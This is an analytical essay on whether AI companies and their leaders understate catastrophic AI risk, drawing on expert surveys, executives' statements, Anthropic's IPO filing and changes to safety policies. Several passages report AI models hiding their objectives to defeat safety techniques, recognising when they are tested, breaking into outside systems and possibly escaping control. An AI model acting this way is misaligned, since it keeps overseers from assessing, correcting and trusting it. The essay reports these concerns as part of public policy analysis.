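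The best existing data may be in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. The organisers know what kind of work the panellists do. Respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

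The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The report gives these medians for experts as a whole, with no means and no separate figures for industry and academia.

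Publishing LEAP's estimates separately for industry professionals and computer scientists would be worthwhile, though it might not settle whether the industry group understates the risk. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of the answers to the broadest question spanned 19 percentage points, presumably from about 1% to 20%. If LEAP's experts disagree as widely, comparing its 57 industry professionals with its 63 computer scientists would reliably detect a bias only if it lowered the industry group's estimated odds of catastrophe by a factor of more than three. Detecting a bias that halved the estimated odds would take about 185 people in each group.

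### What company leaders say

Amodei has given the best-known figure of any chief executive. In a podcast interview in October 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and in September 2025 he spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, including 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. The list does not give the dates or original wording of the estimates, and it does not include Altman or Hassabis.

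Amodei's range can look too low or too high, depending on which respected group it is compared with. It is above the median researcher's 5% and close to the figures listed for two prominent scientists outside the companies, Hinton (10–20%) and Yoshua Bengio (20%). It is far below Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95%, and far above the estimates of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

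Working for an AI company doesn't seem to determine someone's risk estimate, since Amodei's is at least a thousand times LeCun's. But a few leaders who chose to give a number are a poor sample of those who run the companies. Their estimates are also about AI in general, where candour does the least harm to an individual company.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to how Amodei described the risk to Congress. Their book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, contrasts his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe with his testimony in July 2023, in which he compared near-future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, useful machines that can be lethal if badly designed. They call the analogy disingenuous for a technology that he considers so dangerous. Amodei was asking for compulsory safety tests at the time, so he was not dismissing the risk, but a listener would not have guessed from the comparison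 that he put it as high as 10%. A survey that records only numerical estimates would miss this kind of understatement.

### Why the numbers don't line up

The estimates in the table are about different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of the sources, surveyed 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society. Of the invitees the organisers could track, 20% completed the survey. The organisers' online summary, *New paper*, uses the lowest threshold for a catastrophe.

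| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
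| Mixed experts, 2026 (*New paper*) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 types of risk |
| Amodei, 2023 (If Anyone Builds It) | Civilisation-level catastrophe | No deadline | 10–25% |

Covid-19 would have passed the million-death threshold several times over, while LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. An AI that took permanent control and left everyone alive would count in the 2023 survey but not in LEAP's. The deadlines also differ. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% was for the next decade, which is far more alarming than the same figure with no deadline.

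The wording of a question can change risk estimates even when the event barely changes. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. The questions were assigned at random, so the wording probably caused most of the difference. In another study they cite, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were much lower among those who had first seen the odds of other rare events. Comparing estimates between employers is therefore of little use unless everyone answers the same question.

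Asking everyone the same question can still hide a bias if the question combines how fast AI will advance with how dangerous it will be. Suppose an outsider accepts LEAP's median risk estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, treats these as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 30% chance. The outsider's overall risk estimate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%.

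An insider gives rapid progress an 80% chance but, out of loyalty, lowers the risk estimates for slow and rapid progress by a quarter, to 1.5% and 7.5%. The insider's overall estimate is 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 7.5%, or 6.3%, so the biased insider looks more worried than the unbiased outsider. This could easily happen in practice, because Field and colleagues found company researchers more confident than academics that AI would automate AI research. LEAP avoids this problem by asking about slow and rapid progress separately, which is another reason to publish its results by employer.

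### What a gap could mean

If a good survey found that company staff gave lower risk estimates than outsiders, the cause could be pay, inside knowledge or optimists being more willing to take the jobs, especially on product teams. Higher estimates would be just as hard to interpret. Worried people may join safety teams, and some staff may have seen alarming unpublished results. Interviewees also told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptical interviewees added that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

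Selection can produce large gaps between risk estimates without any commercial motive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the 2023 question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%, probably in large part because of who chose to attend. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people at organisations that specialise in AI risk, notes that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave much higher estimates than the others. If pay biased people enough to halve their estimates,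 the effect would be hard to see among differences this large.

Following the same people over time would help to separate differences in who joins AI companies from changes in their estimates after they join. For example, researchers who later join AI companies might start with an average estimate of 12%, and those who stay in universities with 6%. Two years later, the first group's average might have fallen to 10% and the second's risen to 7%. A survey taken only at the end would show that company staff were more worried than academics, which might lead readers to conclude that the companies were not biased. Data from both dates would show that the people who joined were already more worried, and that their average estimate then fell by three percentage points relative to that of the academics.

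That fall could still result from learning something reassuring. People who leave can help show which explanation is right, because they keep most of what they learned but lose their salaries, their colleagues' daily influence and, once they sell their shares, their financial stake. If their estimates rose again after they left, knowledge would be a poor explanation for the original fall. Zarkesh described something similar, having recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left Anthropic, but he was relying on memory and discussing a different belief. People who lost their jobs in a reorganisation or moved for family reasons would be the most informative, since those who resign in protest have usually changed their minds before they leave.

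LEAP's monthly forecasts could provide some of this evidence, but few of its 339 experts are likely to join or leave a frontier developer in a given year. A dedicated study would do better to recruit several hundred doctoral students in machine learning and start asking for their risk estimates well before they apply for jobs, because people may begin to adjust their views as soon as they hope to be hired.

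## What companies have told the public and investors

Nobody has yet run a survey that could isolate how working at an AI company affects someone's private estimate of catastrophic risk. Public statements are easier to study because each has a date, a speaker and an audience. Following one executive over the years shows whether the warnings faded as the money at stake grew, and comparing chief executives shows whether those with more to lose warn less. The cleanest comparison is between what a company told the public and what it told investors within the same few weeks, because the technology and the people hardly change in that time.

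### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2025

Altman made his bluntest statements about AI risk before he had an AI company to protect. He opened a February 2015 blog post by writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. That June he said in public that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. The June remark was a joke, but that doesn't make the blog post less serious. Neither statement could have been marketing for OpenAI, which he and others founded that December.

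By 2023, what Altman said depended heavily on his audience. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out his 2015 line, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. After Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might do the world significant harm, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

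This two-week comparison is fairer than Yudkowsky and Soares's eight-year one, because nothing important about the technology changed in between. It suggests that Altman understated the danger to people who could regulate his company, but only mildly. He was also asking those senators to create an agency to license powerful models, which was unlikely to reassure them, and they could read about the extinction statement in the newspapers.

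In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could say this sincerely, because survival would still be much more likely, so the statement isn't necessarily a retraction. Chief executives often predict what will probably happen, but readers can learn very little about a risk of that size from such predictions.

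In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 2024, Altman named only one specific drawback, disruption to the labour market. His evasive answer to a direct question late that year is more revealing. A Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen when the tool became smarter than people, or decided to take over. Altman replied that the internet and society are already smarter than any one person. As long as no person or company had far more power than everyone else, he said, "I think we know how to deal with that".

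Altman's own company had written the opposite when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023: "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". By late 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team without announcing a solution. Altman was asked about a machine that obeys nobody, but he answered a question about the balance of power between people. Compared with what OpenAI had already published, his answer is the clearest understatement in his record.

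In 2025 Sam Altman changed his position on regulation more than his description of the danger. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring government approval before AI systems could be released. Altman, who had proposed licences himself two years earlier, said that would be "disastrous". The reversal suited OpenAI, which would have needed a licence. But it isn't evidence that he had stopped believing in the risk, because he could still think AI dangerous and consider a licensing agency a poor remedy.

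The rest of that year's record is mixed. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, is optimistic and doesn't mention extinction, but it lists solving the alignment problem first among the things that need to happen. In July, at a Federal Reserve conference, he described three scenarios that frightened him. One was losing control of AI, and another was AI systems taking over gradually without anyone intending it. In November, OpenAI published recommendations that called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. Altman was saying much less about catastrophe in his essays and testimony than he once had, but neither he nor OpenAI had denied the danger.

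### The word "safely"

Reports in early 2026 that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission were accurate, but it is easy to read too much into them. American nonprofits must state their mission in an annual tax return. OpenAI's return for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024 gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, "benefits all of humanity".

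The newer wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. That mission never included the word "safely", though the charter has a section on long-term safety. OpenAI therefore returned to earlier wording rather than removing safety from its charter. It would presumably have kept the word if it cared a great deal about it, but a tax form is weak evidence of what executives believe about catastrophe. The loss of the phrase about financial return seems more significant, because OpenAI was then restructuring to give investors a more ordinary stake in its profits, though this affects its motives rather than how it describes the danger.

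### The warnings return in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic issued more warnings in 2026, even though both were preparing to sell shares. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies steadily say less about risk as they grow wealthier.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in April, after two attacks on his San Francisco home in one week, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He may not have been thinking of extinction. The statements in June were more definite. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes papers from both companies that called for a global slowdown in frontier AI development. Anthropic's paper, *When AI builds itself*, is about AI systems that help create their successors. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company gives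 to prospective shareholders.

Stan finds the timing hard to take seriously. In the same fortnight, both companies released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools to encourage their use, and filed to go public. Ignoring their own warnings may be hypocritical, but it isn't understatement, because the companies still gave the public those warnings.

Amodei went further in September with an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet perhaps six months later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He wanted the industry to slow down and use the extra time well. In a *Sunday Morning* interview, covered in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said, "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

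If we take Amodei literally, he was accusing his own industry of the most serious version of the charge. But "the industry" is vague, and the frontier developer he runs presents itself as the honest exception. His accusation is a useful lead, but like Hinton's, it would need a company, a statement and a date to count as proof.

The economic models explain the year better than steady softening does. They predict that companies will speak fairly freely about AI in general, and both the June papers and Amodei's essay are about the whole industry. A slowdown that binds every company also hurts each one much less than slowing down alone would, and may even protect whoever is ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not pace itself unilaterally, although a month later it did delay one of its own training runs.

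One statement from that autumn fits less neatly because it concerned a company's own new product. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that business is booming while assuring governments that their AI systems are acceptably safe. OpenAI's announcement did both, by frankly admitting what Astra could do and giving an assurance that OpenAI had the danger under control. The models predict this kind of message, and that any understatement will be in the assurance.

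### Specialised laboratories and diversified companies

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. The leaders of larger and more diversified technology companies mostly expressed less concern around that time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, had answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New Yorker in November 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

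Nvidia's example counts against the idea that companies talk about extinction to sell AI. Its value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so hardly anyone gained more from the boom than its shareholders. If frightening people helped sales, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have had a strong reason to do it, but he has not been among the industry's most alarming voices.

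It is hard to tell from their public statements whether Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang were playing down a danger they recognised or did not believe in it. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook "would do the world harm". That concern gave Zuckerberg a motive to play down the risk, but he would also have wanted Musk to be quiet if he thought the fears were hysterical.

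The comparison is harder still because the five executives came to AI by different routes, and their views might have differed just as much if they had all been paid the same. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis went into AI partly because they expected it to transform the world for better or worse. Nadella and Zuckerberg came to it from software and social networks.

The division was also never complete, and it has since blurred. Google is as diversified as Microsoft, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI is that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". In a June 2025 podcast he called the underlying risk of catastrophe "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic that people would unite to prevent it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, although Nadella didn't.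 In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said the company would abandon a system at risk of escaping human control.

Zuckerberg has also moved toward acknowledging the risks, though not as far. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download, but he didn't mention extinction. Huang's position has hardly changed. In January 2026, he complained on a podcast that respected people were doing damage with stories about the end of the world.

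Specialised and diversified companies did differ in 2023, but by 2026 the sharper contrast was between Nvidia, which mainly sells the equipment, and the companies that use it to build the most capable models. Building such models may make their dangers harder to dismiss, or the companies that build them may also need to look responsible, while a chipmaker can leave that to its customers. We can't tell from the statements alone which explanation is right.

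### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, roughly four and a half times the 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

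Besides catastrophic risks, the 93 pages cover a dispute with the Pentagon, opposition to data centres, dependence on a few large customers and the danger of losing key staff, so their length isn't a good measure of alarm. Anthropic's statements about catastrophe are more informative, and they are much more guarded on some subjects than on others.

Anthropic's SEC filing was very guarded about extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the key sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objects that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The quoted sentence is indeed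 passive, and it attributes the concerns to some of Anthropic's staff and other researchers rather than to the company itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, compares the warning with Amodei's public estimate of 10–25%, which is far more definite.

Anthropic was much blunter about its own products, writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It called its safeguards "incomplete" and said people had already got around them. According to Nolan, it also disclosed that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Because those models increasingly carry out Anthropic's safety research, a misaligned model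 could undermine the research meant to detect its misalignment.

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September, and The Straits Times carried its account in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the draft, Anthropic said that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Mills quotes another admission, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

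The table compares these passages with what Anthropic's people were telling the public in September 2026.

| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Hubinger, speaking for himself) | "Concerns have been raised" (ABC News) |
| Safeguards | "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM) | Incomplete, possibly outdated, already circumvented (ABC News) |
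| Speed | "We need to slow down" (CBS News) | Continuous, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (The Straits Times) |

Anthropic gave investors a weaker statement about extinction than it gave the public, but a franker one about safeguards, so the three rows don't show it consistently telling investors less about danger. None of the statements contradict each other outright, since the strongest safeguards in an industry can still be incomplete, and a company can want everyone to slow down while releasing models as fast as its rivals do. But a newspaper reader who saw only the spokesperson's claim would have had a more favorable impression of the safeguards than a shareholder who read the filing.

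This is roughly what the disclosure models predict. Anthropic was most candid about its own products in the one document where leaving something out could lead to a lawsuit. Critics can accuse the company of putting these weaknesses where few members of the public will look, but not of hiding them, since the prospectus is public.

Anthropic also told investors less than it told the public about the resources it devotes to safety. It told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that its returns are uncertain, but the draft that Reuters saw gave no spending figure. Earlier in September the company had said publicly that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If so, pressure from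 investors can make a company look less cautious than it is, which the simple argument from motive does not account for.

### Why risk factors are imperfect evidence

A company is liable for what it leaves out, so its lawyers list even remote hazards. A long list of things that "could" or "may" happen is therefore weak evidence of what managers expect.

The format also changes what a company describes, because a risk factor has to explain how an investor might lose money, even when the risk is the end of the world. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and it largely did. In passages that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that if models develop too fast to be made safe, this "could adversely affect our business". An exception is the sentence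 about existential risks, which names humanity as the potential victim.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that a business can mislead investors by presenting a problem as possible when it has already happened. Companies therefore have a legal reason to disclose when a problem has already happened. Anthropic's statements that people have circumvented its safeguards and that its models have demonstrated dangerous abilities are factual claims it can be sued over. They deserve much more weight than its statement that AI could threaten humanity. The filing also reports several incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

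Legal caution alone can't explain why Anthropic mentioned existential risk. The same securities laws apply to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, whose lawyers are no less careful. In their annual reports for 2024, those companies listed more familiar problems with AI. Microsoft mentioned flawed algorithms and biased data, while Meta and Alphabet listed harms such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Reuters found that few public companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Extinction would be as bad for Alphabet's shareholders as for Anthropic's, and the head of Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, signed the extinction statement in 2023.

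One explanation is that Anthropic's managers take the danger more seriously. Another is that public statements by its staff left the lawyers little choice, whereas Alphabet's lawyers have faced no comparable pressure. State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, its own head of alignment science would have publicly contradicted a document filed with the regulator. On this account, employees who speak publicly make it riskier for their company to stay silent, and Hubinger's posts may have helped to put the sentence in the prospectus.

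OpenAI could provide a better test. It has also filed confidentially, but its risk factors won't be public until it is closer to selling shares. Its leaders have said almost as much about extinction as Anthropic's have, so its lawyers face a similar problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked in September how the two companies' law firms would word a risk of ending civilisation. Anthropic's lawyers have now supplied wording that OpenAI could follow. If OpenAI uses similar wording, that will be weaker evidence of what its executives believe than the same sentence would have been a year earlier.

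### Amodei's answer to Anderson Cooper

In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" The wording came from the controversy over Coxon's resignation. PBS News Hour reported that Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Hubinger had then adopted the phrase.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res, calls Anthropic's communications "slimy" and uses this exchange as an example. He complains that Amodei changed the subject to whom Coxon was criticising, and writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". Soares is a committed critic who wants AI development stopped, but he published video clips with his article, so readers don't have to rely on his account.

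His complaint is fair if his description is accurate. Cooper asked whether Amodei believed something could happen, and Amodei could have answered "yes, though I think it's unlikely." Amodei had said nearly that before, when he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI couldn't possibly kill everyone.

The phrase "not all that high" is harder to interpret. People use such phrases for anything well below even odds, though they wouldn't describe a 10% chance of a plane crash that way. The quotation is also only a few words from a longer answer and may omit a qualification. If Amodei still held his published estimate, the phrase understated the risk as he saw it. If his estimate had fallen, he could have given the new one. A lower estimate would have been surprising, because he had just warned of rogue agents taking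 over the internet.

Securities law might be an innocent reason for caution on television. Once a company has filed to sell shares, regulators may treat a promotional interview with its executives as an improper offer. But the restriction didn't stop Amodei from telling CBS in the same month that the industry had lied and needed to slow down. He was also candid with Cooper in an interview broadcast in November 2025, saying he was uncomfortable with a few AI leaders, including himself, deciding the technology's future, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

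Amodei was willing to say that AI was moving too fast, that companies had misled people and that he shouldn't be in charge, but he became vague when Cooper asked what he personally believed about extinction. Although one interview answer carries less weight than the written record, it is an example of the company's best-known advocate of candour being less than candid.

### How the companies explain the differences

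OpenAI and Anthropic have both attributed changes in tone to new evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, which called for extreme caution with each new system. It now saw the technology as a series of gradual improvements, and thought it could learn about safety by releasing them. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, explained the opposite change. He said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, and called its "exponential" growth a "warning sign" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*).

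Both explanations are reasonable, and people should change their minds when the evidence changes. But new evidence should change what an executive tells every audience at about the same time, so it can't explain why the statement Altman signed was more alarming than his Senate testimony two weeks earlier.

Different occasions call for different subjects. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay published in October 2024 about how well things could go, Amodei wrote that most people underestimate the risks of AI as well as its benefits. Some readers took the essay as a retreat from his earlier warnings, but an essay about benefits that includes this statement doesn't understate the risks. The audience is a less convincing reason for leaving out the danger when it has asked about it, as Blumenthal and Cooper both did.

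If the race model with an outsider is right, AI companies would give legislators the mildest account of the risk. Altman's 2023 testimony and Amodei's comparison of AI to cars and aeroplanes that July both fit this prediction. However, critics picked these examples because they looked bad.

More recently, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 left out the ideas in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said this was partly because the ideas were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, arguing that lawmakers take a company's draft as what it is asking for and as the starting point for negotiation. Cimino's explanation is plausible for a bill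 written within weeks of the essay, but it will be much less so if Anthropic's proposals still omit those ideas a year from now.

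## What companies did when caution was costly

Holding back a profitable model can cost a company far more than issuing a warning, so critics and defenders of AI companies both point to what the companies did when caution was expensive. This conduct is good evidence of what managers believe, but only indirect evidence that a company understates risk, because a company can be reckless without misleading anyone.

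### Promises that gave way

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the new version, Anthropic would still delay if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

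The race model predicts this sort of change, and Anthropic announced it openly. But the change also casts doubt on the earlier assurance. For more than two years, Anthropic had publicly said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. It then withdrew that promise without having paused under it. The promise had made the danger look better controlled than it was, as had OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

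Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025 that got less attention. Shortly before releasing a model that needed a higher level of security under its policy, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but a company that loosens a standard just before it has to meet it can't cite its compliance as strong evidence of safety.

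OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025. Under the new text, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. Both companies were fairly candid that their precautions depended on their rivals. OpenAI's last condition is the weak point, because the company would be judging its own case when a competitor had just overtaken it.

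### Hurried tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, testers had about six months, and one of them said they discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could well be true of tests that a computer can run and score, but it's a weaker answer for tests in which an expert spends weeks finding out what a model can be coaxed into doing. METR also noted that it had relatively little time to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model that month.

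Short tests lead companies to understate risk when their system cards leave out the time and effort behind a result, because readers can't tell whether "we found no sign of a dangerous ability" came after six days of testing or six months. The problem persisted in 2026, when OpenAI executives reportedly responded to two employees' warnings by insisting on speed.

AI companies have released some models before publishing their system cards, and others without publishing one at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, although the public was already using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later. Since January 2026, California's transparency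 act has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a late report may now break the law.

Publishing a report late is a mild form of selective disclosure if the report turns out to be alarming, and otherwise it is just untidy. Readers can't tell which until the report appears, and by then most of the press coverage is over.

### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft bill

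Companies have often warned of AI's dangers while resisting laws meant to reduce them. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

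A company can oppose a law without denying the danger. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 mainly by saying that the federal government should regulate AI and that a state law would drive talent away. In its claim about GPT-3, OpenAI was directly describing its own product to people who could restrict it, and the economic models predict understatement in that situation. But GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards, and the claim was probably right.

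The AI industry is also divided over regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict state regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Anthropic's reputation as the company that wants regulation suffered in October 2026, when its draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked. The draft would have overridden parts of state law. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but only if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Mowshowitz objected that the developer would probably choose this evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, and thought Anthropic was prioritizing its business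 interests.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. According to Anthropic, the US government had recently used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cimino also said the draft took its risk thresholds from California law, and that the company would revise the section on state laws.

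The draft is hard to reconcile with what Amodei was telling the public. In June he had argued that the government should have the power to stop dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Someone who had read only the draft would have thought the danger less urgent than someone who had read his essays. Amodei has since moved away from the draft. He wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm (discussed in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The next version of the bill should help show whether the criticism changed Anthropic's position or the draft had never represented it well.

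### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and many well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company says could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced, but a less unfair one of the May 2025 change.

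The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and Nate Soares. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. In Constantin (2026), *'Not a safe AI company'*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

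The list is impressively broad, which makes the statement less useful for deciding whether companies understate risk. Soares presumably signed because he thinks Anthropic's precautions fall far short of the danger. An accelerationist could sign because he thinks Anthropic made up the danger to gain power. Both can agree that Anthropic is not a safe AI company but disagree about whether it understates or overstates the risk. A few signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI.

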